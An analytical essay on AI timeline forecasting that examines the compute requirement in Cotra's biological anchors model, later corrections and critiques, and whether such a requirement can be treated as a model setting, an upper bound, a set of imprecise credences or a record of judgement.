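The headline date of 2030 is the mean of three scenarios that use both changes and give dates from 2026 to 2035. If Crox had corrected only the growth rates, the model would have given a date of late 2034.

The new requirement was about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's 10^36. Crox counted both using 2022 algorithms. Crox estimated that the best AI systems of late 2024 had used about 10^27 effective FLOP, and guessed that they could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% of tasks would take six orders of magnitude more compute, so going from 2.5% to 100% would take a little over five.

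This may well be a better estimate than Davidson's, because it starts from systems that exist. But Crox called the 2.5% hard to ground in data and thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. In a conservative scenario, Crox used 1% and a gap of eight orders of magnitude, which gives 10^35 FLOP. Crox's estimate was still a judgement, like the one it replaced, because nobody had observed the requirement.

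No one has observed the corrected date either. In February 2026 Alexander compared it with other people's forecasts, some of which came from successors to Cotra's model. The AI Futures Project, for example, presents its work as part of the same series. Agreement among these forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among forecasts by people who had never read Cotra's report.

Even a perfect record of predicting growth rates would be weak evidence about the compute requirement. Forecasters A and B could both have predicted that effective compute would grow by a factor of 10.7 a year. The data would be equally probable on both views, so the ratio between them would stay at 1 to 1. A higher growth rate brings both their dates closer but doesn't change how likely a requirement of 10^36 FLOP is relative to one of 10^30. A correct date would be better evidence, but only together with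 a measured growth rate, since different requirements can imply the same date at different growth rates.

Cotra used a different rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor, because if the requirement was already very low in 2020, researchers probably had less room to reduce it further. On that reasoning, rapid progress is weak evidence against the lowest anchors. However, measurements of this progress concern systems below human level, and researchers could greatly reduce the compute those systems need without getting any closer to the minimum for human-level AI.

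### Replies to the retrospective

David Schneider-Joseph criticized the requirement more directly in a comment on Alexander's post. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, plus or minus one. She based this partly on comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later. Alexander repeated the comment in *Open Thread 422* (2026), saying he hadn't heard the point before and asking whether everybody had missed it.

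This matters more now that algorithms seem to have improved so quickly. At Cotra's rate of 1.3 times a year, a figure assigned to a year two decades off would be wrong by a factor of about 190. At three times a year, the factor would be 3.5 billion, or nine and a half orders of magnitude. One reply to Schneider-Joseph was that Cotra had also compared AI systems' abilities with those of animals with similar numbers of neurons, a comparison that does change as AI improves. That probably keeps the error well below nine and a half orders of magnitude, but a distribution in 2020 FLOP needs evidence about 2020, and some of Cotra's evidence wasn't about any particular year.

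Yudkowsky disputed Alexander's statement that no paradigm shift had occurred, replying that he had never thought one was necessary. He wrote that improvements within deep learning would be enough to invalidate the forecast, and that letting models compute for longer before they answer was one such improvement. Alexander had thought this change too small to count. They agreed about what had happened in AI but disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had predicted it, because his original wording didn't say how large a change had to be. Partial checks therefore also need questions that pass the clarity test.

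Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested that social pressure had largely fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance. If she had started with the right rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to reach a date that sounded reasonable. Alexander answered that she had little freedom, since Hernandez and Brown's was the only study of its kind available. Cotra did know of an older study of six other fields, but hadn't examined it closely. Ngo replied that she could have reached an earlier date in 2020 by other routes, because when she moved her median to 2040 two years later, she gave about five reasons, and none of them was simply faster algorithmic progress.

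It is hard to see how anyone could settle whether Ngo is right. But if he is, correcting one input and leaving the rest alone doesn't show what the model would have predicted with better data, because other inputs would have been adjusted too. The requirement distribution would be the easiest to adjust, because Cotra set its weights by judgement and no data could contradict them.

Another critic objected to Alexander's remark that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The critic imagined an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5% but gives a 10% chance to the Second Coming and another 10% to the arrival of aliens with advanced technology. The two extremes might cancel out, but a prime minister would still doubt the remaining 80%. The comparison is unfair to the evolution anchor, which at least describes a process that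 did produce intelligence. But the stability of the average shows only that the distribution is roughly symmetrical, which it could be even if it were centred on the wrong value.

### Substitutes for a resolution

One alternative is to trust people who have done well on questions that resolve sooner. The tournament is discouraging here, because its superforecasters had excellent records and still badly underestimated spending on AI. They also expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the tournament's experts expected 2030. AI reached that level in July 2025, earlier than both groups expected.

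Forecasts that cover decades sometimes resolve. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, covering periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster over time for the forecasts about borders.

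Long-range forecasting is possible in some fields, and expertise sometimes helps. But nuclear proliferation is a favourable case because the situation changes slowly, the same question applies to many countries, and everyone can agree on most of the answers. The compute requirement is a single case, and no earlier result shows whether expertise helps people forecast it.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for questions that may never resolve. Forecasters earn rewards for predicting the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters. If each group expects the other to think carefully and honestly, its best strategy is to do the same. On questions that did have answers, forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for being right. The researchers also used the method to estimate how many lives different Covid-19 policies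 would save, a case where nobody could observe the results of policies that governments didn't choose.

That problem resembles the 2020 hypothetical, so reciprocal scoring could give forecasters a reason to think hard about the compute requirement. But it can't detect an error that both groups share. Two groups of superforecasters who both predicted a largest training run of $35 million would have scored very well against each other. The method would also give good scores on a question with no correct answer, such as the best length for a novel, if the two groups had similar tastes.

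A forecaster's answers can also be checked against each other without waiting for an outcome. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year was 3.75% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, according to Hadshar. The experts' medians were 16% and 10%. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so a single person who gave either pair of answers would have made a mistake. Such checks can show that a set of probabilities needs revising, but A's and B's distributions would both pass them.

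## Readings that need no fact about the requirement

If nobody can define the compute requirement precisely enough for it to have a value, then forecaster A's median of 10^36 FLOP and forecaster B's of 10^30 are guesses about a number that doesn't exist, and no outcome could show which was closer. Their distributions might still be useful. Someone could treat the requirement as a parameter in a model that predicts dates, or use a distribution only to put an upper bound on when human-level AI is likely to arrive. They could also keep several distributions at once, or treat each one as a record of what somebody thinks.

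### A setting in a model

A forecaster can treat the requirement as an input to a model that predicts dates, and ask only that the dates be right. This is appealing because people can observe when human-level AI arrives, but not how much compute the algorithms of 2020 would have needed to reach it.

De Finetti provided a good precedent for using parameters in this way. Suppose someone is about to toss an unfamiliar coin many times and thinks the order of the results carries no information. Their credence in any sequence then depends only on how many heads and tails it contains. Statisticians call such credences exchangeable. De Finetti's representation theorem applies if the tosses could go on indefinitely. It proves that this person's credences are exactly those of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads, θ, and who spreads their credence over the possible values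 of θ. For a particular sequence with h heads and t tails,

credence in the sequence = average of θ^h × (1 − θ)^t

where the average runs over the values of θ, weighted by how credible the person finds each one.

If they find every value from 0 to 1 equally credible, the formula gives 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails, and 1/6 for each of the two mixed orders. Seeing heads on the first toss raises their credence in heads on the second from 1/2 to 2/3. They could have assigned those four probabilities without thinking about θ, which just summarises what they expect to see. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, describe parameters in de Finetti's approach as "just a tool in the learning process" that leads from past observations to predictions.

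De Finetti didn't accept every parameter, though. According to *Quantitative comparisons between finitary posterior distributions and Bayesian posterior distributions* (Bassetti, 2008), he thought people should be able to test hypotheses about a parameter by experiment, at least in theory. With the coin, they can count the heads in a long series of tosses. The compute requirement has no such series, because AI reaches human level for the first time only once. Companies do many training runs, but the results aren't exchangeable. Later runs are bigger and use better algorithms, so a success in 2020 followed by a failure in 2032 would be much more surprising than the reverse.

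Without repetition, the observations can't determine what to believe about the parameter. Someone who gives 50% to heads on a single toss might be sure the coin is fair, or sure that it has either two heads or two tails without knowing which. These beliefs give different credences for two heads in a row (25% and 50%), but the difference has no consequences if nobody will ever toss the coin again.

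Similarly, a date doesn't determine a compute requirement. Take a training run of 10^23 FLOP in 2020 as the starting point. Suppose effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from there, the rate that Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and the requirement is 10^36 FLOP. Human-level AI then arrives after

(36 − 23) / log(10.7) = 13 / 1.029 ≈ 12.6 years

With growth of 3.6-fold a year, the rate Cotra and Davidson expected, and a requirement of 10^30 FLOP, it arrives after

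(30 − 23) / log(3.6) = 7 / 0.556 ≈ 12.6 years

Both models pass or fail the same test, although their requirements differ by a factor of a million.

People can tell these two models apart early by measuring the growth rate. But even a perfect measurement wouldn't determine the requirement, because compute may not be the only obstacle. Suppose growth is 10.7-fold a year, the requirement is 10^30 FLOP, and companies need 12.6 years to collect the right training data. They would have enough compute after 6.8 years but would have to wait for the data, so human-level AI would arrive after 12.6 years, the same date as before.

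The main problem with judging a model only by its dates is that they don't show whether compute or data is holding AI back, which a government considering restrictions on chip sales needs to know. If the requirement is 10^36 FLOP and data is plentiful, a one-off tenfold increase in compute brings human-level AI about a year closer, but the increase makes no difference if data is the obstacle.

Followers of de Finetti face a similar problem with chance. Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, points out that a strict follower wouldn't say that radium atoms have a half-life, since that is a claim about chances. Schwarz prefers a milder version, in which people can keep talking about chances to express patterns in their beliefs about outcomes. A forecaster could talk about the compute requirement in the same way, to express beliefs about which training runs would succeed and what would happen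 if compute grew faster. That would make the requirement useful for policy, but it would also reintroduce the hypotheticals that this reading was supposed to avoid.

### A limit on the date

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI with one giant run of trial and error. He thinks it more likely that companies will gradually widen and combine narrower systems. Climate models try to include every major influence on temperature, he writes, but Cotra's model leaves out influences that will almost certainly matter. He therefore doesn't treat its median as the most likely year. He uses the model to judge which probabilities are hard to defend:

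| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Probabilities he could sympathise with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 companies could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain, even on tasks where a single attempt takes a huge amount of computation. Researchers would also have had forty years to deal with other obstacles. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. He would normally translate that into a 60% to 65% probability that it arrives by 2060, but he lowers the figure to 50% because he thinks such a claim carries a burden of proof.

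An upper limit on the compute needed can be true even if there is no exact requirement. If the requirement for the experts of 2020 is a band from 10^32 to 10^36 FLOP, 10^37 FLOP is still definitely enough. A forecaster who only wants to know when compute will be plentiful doesn't need an exact requirement.

Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky relied on this reading, since a route to human-level AI that needs less compute would only bring the date forward. He added that the method gives no reason to abandon an earlier date based on other grounds.

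If Yudkowsky is right that Cotra's route to human-level AI might not work, her figure may be wrong as an upper bound as well as an estimate. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his imaginary spokesperson for Open Philanthropy objects that Yudkowsky can't also call the estimate predictably too high, since it is an upper limit if the route would work but might be too low if it wouldn't. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice to that". He replies that the calculation reveals very little about when human-level AI will arrive, and that his own view of AI, which doesn't depend on the calculation, implies that Cotra's dates are too late.

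The value of the limit therefore depends on how likely some affordable route is to work. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to that, and 75% to researchers overcoming the other obstacles by 2060 if it does. The probability of transformative AI by 2060 is then at least

0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

Someone who gives the route only a 30% chance of working gets a minimum of about 23%, and any probability above that has to come from routes the calculation doesn't cover. Both forecasters can accept every figure about prices and brains in Cotra's report.

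The limits on how much probability to give early dates now look less convincing. Karnofsky had trouble understanding how anyone could give more than 50% to transformative AI by 2036. By February 2026, according to Alexander, most dates under discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so giving it more than 50% had become fairly ordinary. The compute argument was always weaker against early dates than against late ones, because it can't rule out a way to build such AI with less compute.

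### A set of distributions

Some philosophers think that poor evidence calls for a set of credences instead of a single one. Elga (2010) rejects this idea in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but first illustrates it with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see why anyone should assign a probability of 54%, 18% or any other exact figure to the next object being toothpaste.

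The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a set of probability distributions to a committee whose members each have one distribution. The statistician Peter Walley argued that beliefs should reflect a lack of evidence by being indeterminate. The philosopher James Joyce contrasts someone who has watched a coin land heads in half of a hundred tosses with someone who knows nothing about a coin. Both might give 50% to heads, but the first has much more evidence. With sets, the first person's credence is just 50%, while the second person's covers everything from 0% to 100%.

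A forecaster could include one distribution for each reasonable way of answering the open questions about compute. The earlier examples already provide three members, who give different probabilities that a run worth 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms is enough for human-level AI. Suppose a government office can spend $10 million on a programme that would prevent all the losses it would otherwise suffer if the run succeeded. The table shows the expected loss without the programme when either $200 million or $50 million is at stake:

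| Member of the set | Probability that the run succeeds | $200 million at stake | $50 million at stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cognitive tasks, median 10^36 FLOP | 7% | $14 million | $3.5 million |
| 20% of tasks, median 10^32 FLOP | 31% | $62 million | $15.5 million |
| All cognitive tasks, median 10^31 FLOP | 40% | $80 million | $20 million |

With $200 million at stake, every member expects to lose more than the programme costs, so the office should buy it. With $50 million at stake, only the member at 7% would choose not to buy it.

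One rule for such disagreements, Isaac Levi's, lets the office choose any option that is best according to at least one member, provided the option meets some further conditions that depend on what the office values. Another, from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, is to choose the option whose worst expected result is best. The worst expected loss is $20 million without the programme and $10 million with it, so this rule favours buying the programme. But the rule counts only members that are reliable enough, so if the office dismissed the 31% and 40% figures as unreliable, it would favour saving the money.

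Elga objects that no rule of this kind is satisfactory. His argument uses a pair of bets, which we can adapt to the two members who mean the same thing by human-level AI, at 7% and 40%:

- **Bet A** loses $80 if the run succeeds and wins $20 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B** wins $85 if the run succeeds and loses $15 if it doesn't.

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whatever happens. Bet A has an expected value of $13 for the member at 7% and −$20 for the member at 40%. Bet B has an expected value of −$8 for the first and $25 for the second. Because the members disagree about each bet, a permissive rule allows the forecaster to turn down Bet A and then Bet B, even if the forecaster knew from the start that both were coming. Turning down both gives up a guaranteed $5. Someone with a single credence would never turn down both, because Bet A is attractive at any credence below 20% and Bet B at any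 credence above 15%.

A stricter rule avoids the problem by requiring the forecaster to act on the midpoint, 23.5%, and so to pay up to exactly $23.50 for a ticket worth $100 if the run succeeds. But Elga argues that if the evidence is too poor to support an exact credence, it is strange for it to support an exact price.

The forecaster could also plan to accept Bet B if they turn down Bet A. Elga replies that Bet B's possible payoffs are the same whether or not the forecaster has already refused Bet A, so it is hard to see why the refusal should matter to someone who cares only about money. Refusing Bet A also can't narrow the forecaster's set of credences, because the refusal isn't evidence about the training run, just as putting on a rain poncho isn't evidence that it will rain.

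Levi accepts that a rational person may turn down both bets, since they need not use the same distribution for both decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue against Elga that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. This seems right when someone can compare whole plans in advance, because taking both bets is $5 better than taking neither under every distribution in the set. Elga's objection is more worrying for an office that decides one budget at a time, because it might fund half of the programme based on one distribution and cancel the rest based on another.

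Walley and Joyce are concerned with poor evidence about a single claim, but two of the members in the table disagree about what "human-level" means. If only AI that can do every task would cause the $50 million loss, the 31% figure is about the wrong event, and the office should remove it from the set. Specifying what causes the loss therefore removes members that differ only in their definitions. The 7% and 40% figures would stay in the set because they reflect different judgements about how much compute the same system would need.

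### A record of someone's judgement

A distribution can also be useful just because it makes somebody's opinion explicit. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* presents the AI Futures Project's model in roughly this way, as a more transparent means of weighing considerations that the forecasters would otherwise weigh in their heads. They write that only some of the settings come from data and the rest are "intuitive guesses", which readers can change.

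The model's developers also adjust its result. Eli Lifland, for example, moved his median date for automated coding from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. Readers can see how much of his forecast comes from the model and how much from the adjustment.

Explicit numbers also help people find where they disagree. Suppose the best current system is worth 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. One forecaster thinks human-level AI needs 10^35 FLOP and that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, so it is six years away. Another thinks it needs 10^37 FLOP and that growth is half as fast, so it is 16 years away. If the second forecaster adopted only the first one's requirement, they would expect human-level AI in 12 years. If they adopted only the first one's growth rate, they would expect it in eight. The growth rate matters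 more to their disagreement, and they can measure it.

Cotra stated her estimate of algorithmic progress separately in her report and expected many readers to want to change it. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed to this estimate as a weak part of the model, and others later replaced it with better data. If she had published only a median of 2050, they would have had much more trouble finding the mistake.

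Sceptics think the harm from such numbers outweighs this benefit. Yudkowsky argues that a long, careful report with several alternative calculations makes readers trust the result more, even if it lists all the ways it could be wrong. He also cites Charles Platt's old joke that forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050, and Yudkowsky suspects that its settings were loose enough to produce the number that sounded reasonable. Karnofsky replied that his own median was 40 years away, and that some people using the same analysis gave 15 years or less.

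*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that averaging several estimates doesn't help if the method that produced them is unsound. If a calculation has five steps and each is wrong by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is usually within a factor of five, but one step that has no connection to reality can ruin the whole calculation.

A commenter on that post describes a way to be useful without giving a number. In 2015 the commenter's employer wanted an estimate of the size of the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts, but different reasonable assumptions gave answers more than three orders of magnitude apart. The commenter explained this in the report's introduction and spent the rest on a flowchart of how the market might develop and how to respond in each case. Cotra's anchors are seventeen orders of magnitude apart, so the case for doing this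 with compute looks even stronger.

But a company with a flowchart still has to decide how much to spend on each branch, and the office that could lose $50 million is in the same position. If the office cares only about expected losses and declines the $10 million programme, it acts as if the run had less than a 20% chance of success, even if it never mentions a probability. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that people implicitly give more weight to some futures than to others when they plan, and that his own behaviour seems to imply a median well before 2050. But he doesn't expect the implied probabilities to be very good, and he recommends policies that don't rely on more than two years' warning.

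The sceptics seem right that a headline such as "2052" suggests much more knowledge than anybody has. That is a good reason to round the number and show the judgements behind it. People will make decisions anyway, and hiding the judgements would give others less chance to correct them.

A distribution can record a forecaster's judgement even if the requirement has no value, but then A's and B's medians don't contradict each other. The two forecasters disagree only if their numbers also imply conflicting claims about something else, such as a date or what next year's largest training run will be able to do.

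### Which conclusions change

Forecasters don't have to choose one of these readings before using a distribution. They can take each conclusion they want to draw and see what happens to it on all four:

| Conclusion | Setting in a model | Limit on the date | Set of distributions | Record of judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-level AI this century is likely enough to plan for | Holds if the model's dates are reliable | Holds if some affordable route is likely to work | Holds if every member gives it enough probability | Holds for anyone who shares the judgement |
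| The median year is 2050 | Holds as the model's output | Doesn't follow | Becomes a range of years | Becomes one person's opinion |
| The requirement is probably above 10^34 FLOP | Has no meaning apart from the dates | Doesn't follow, since the limit is only from above | Holds for some members | Describes the forecaster |

A forecaster who relies on the claim about 10^34 FLOP has to argue that a compute requirement exists, and to specify the algorithms, experts and definition of success it assumes. Someone who only wants to justify planning for human-level AI this century doesn't have to decide whether such a requirement exists.

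The same check shows when a disagreement is worth resolving. With $200 million at stake, the office should buy the programme at any probability above 5%, so it doesn't need to choose between 7% and 40%. With $50 million at stake, it needs to know whether the probability is above 20%, and further work on the compute estimate might be worth paying for.
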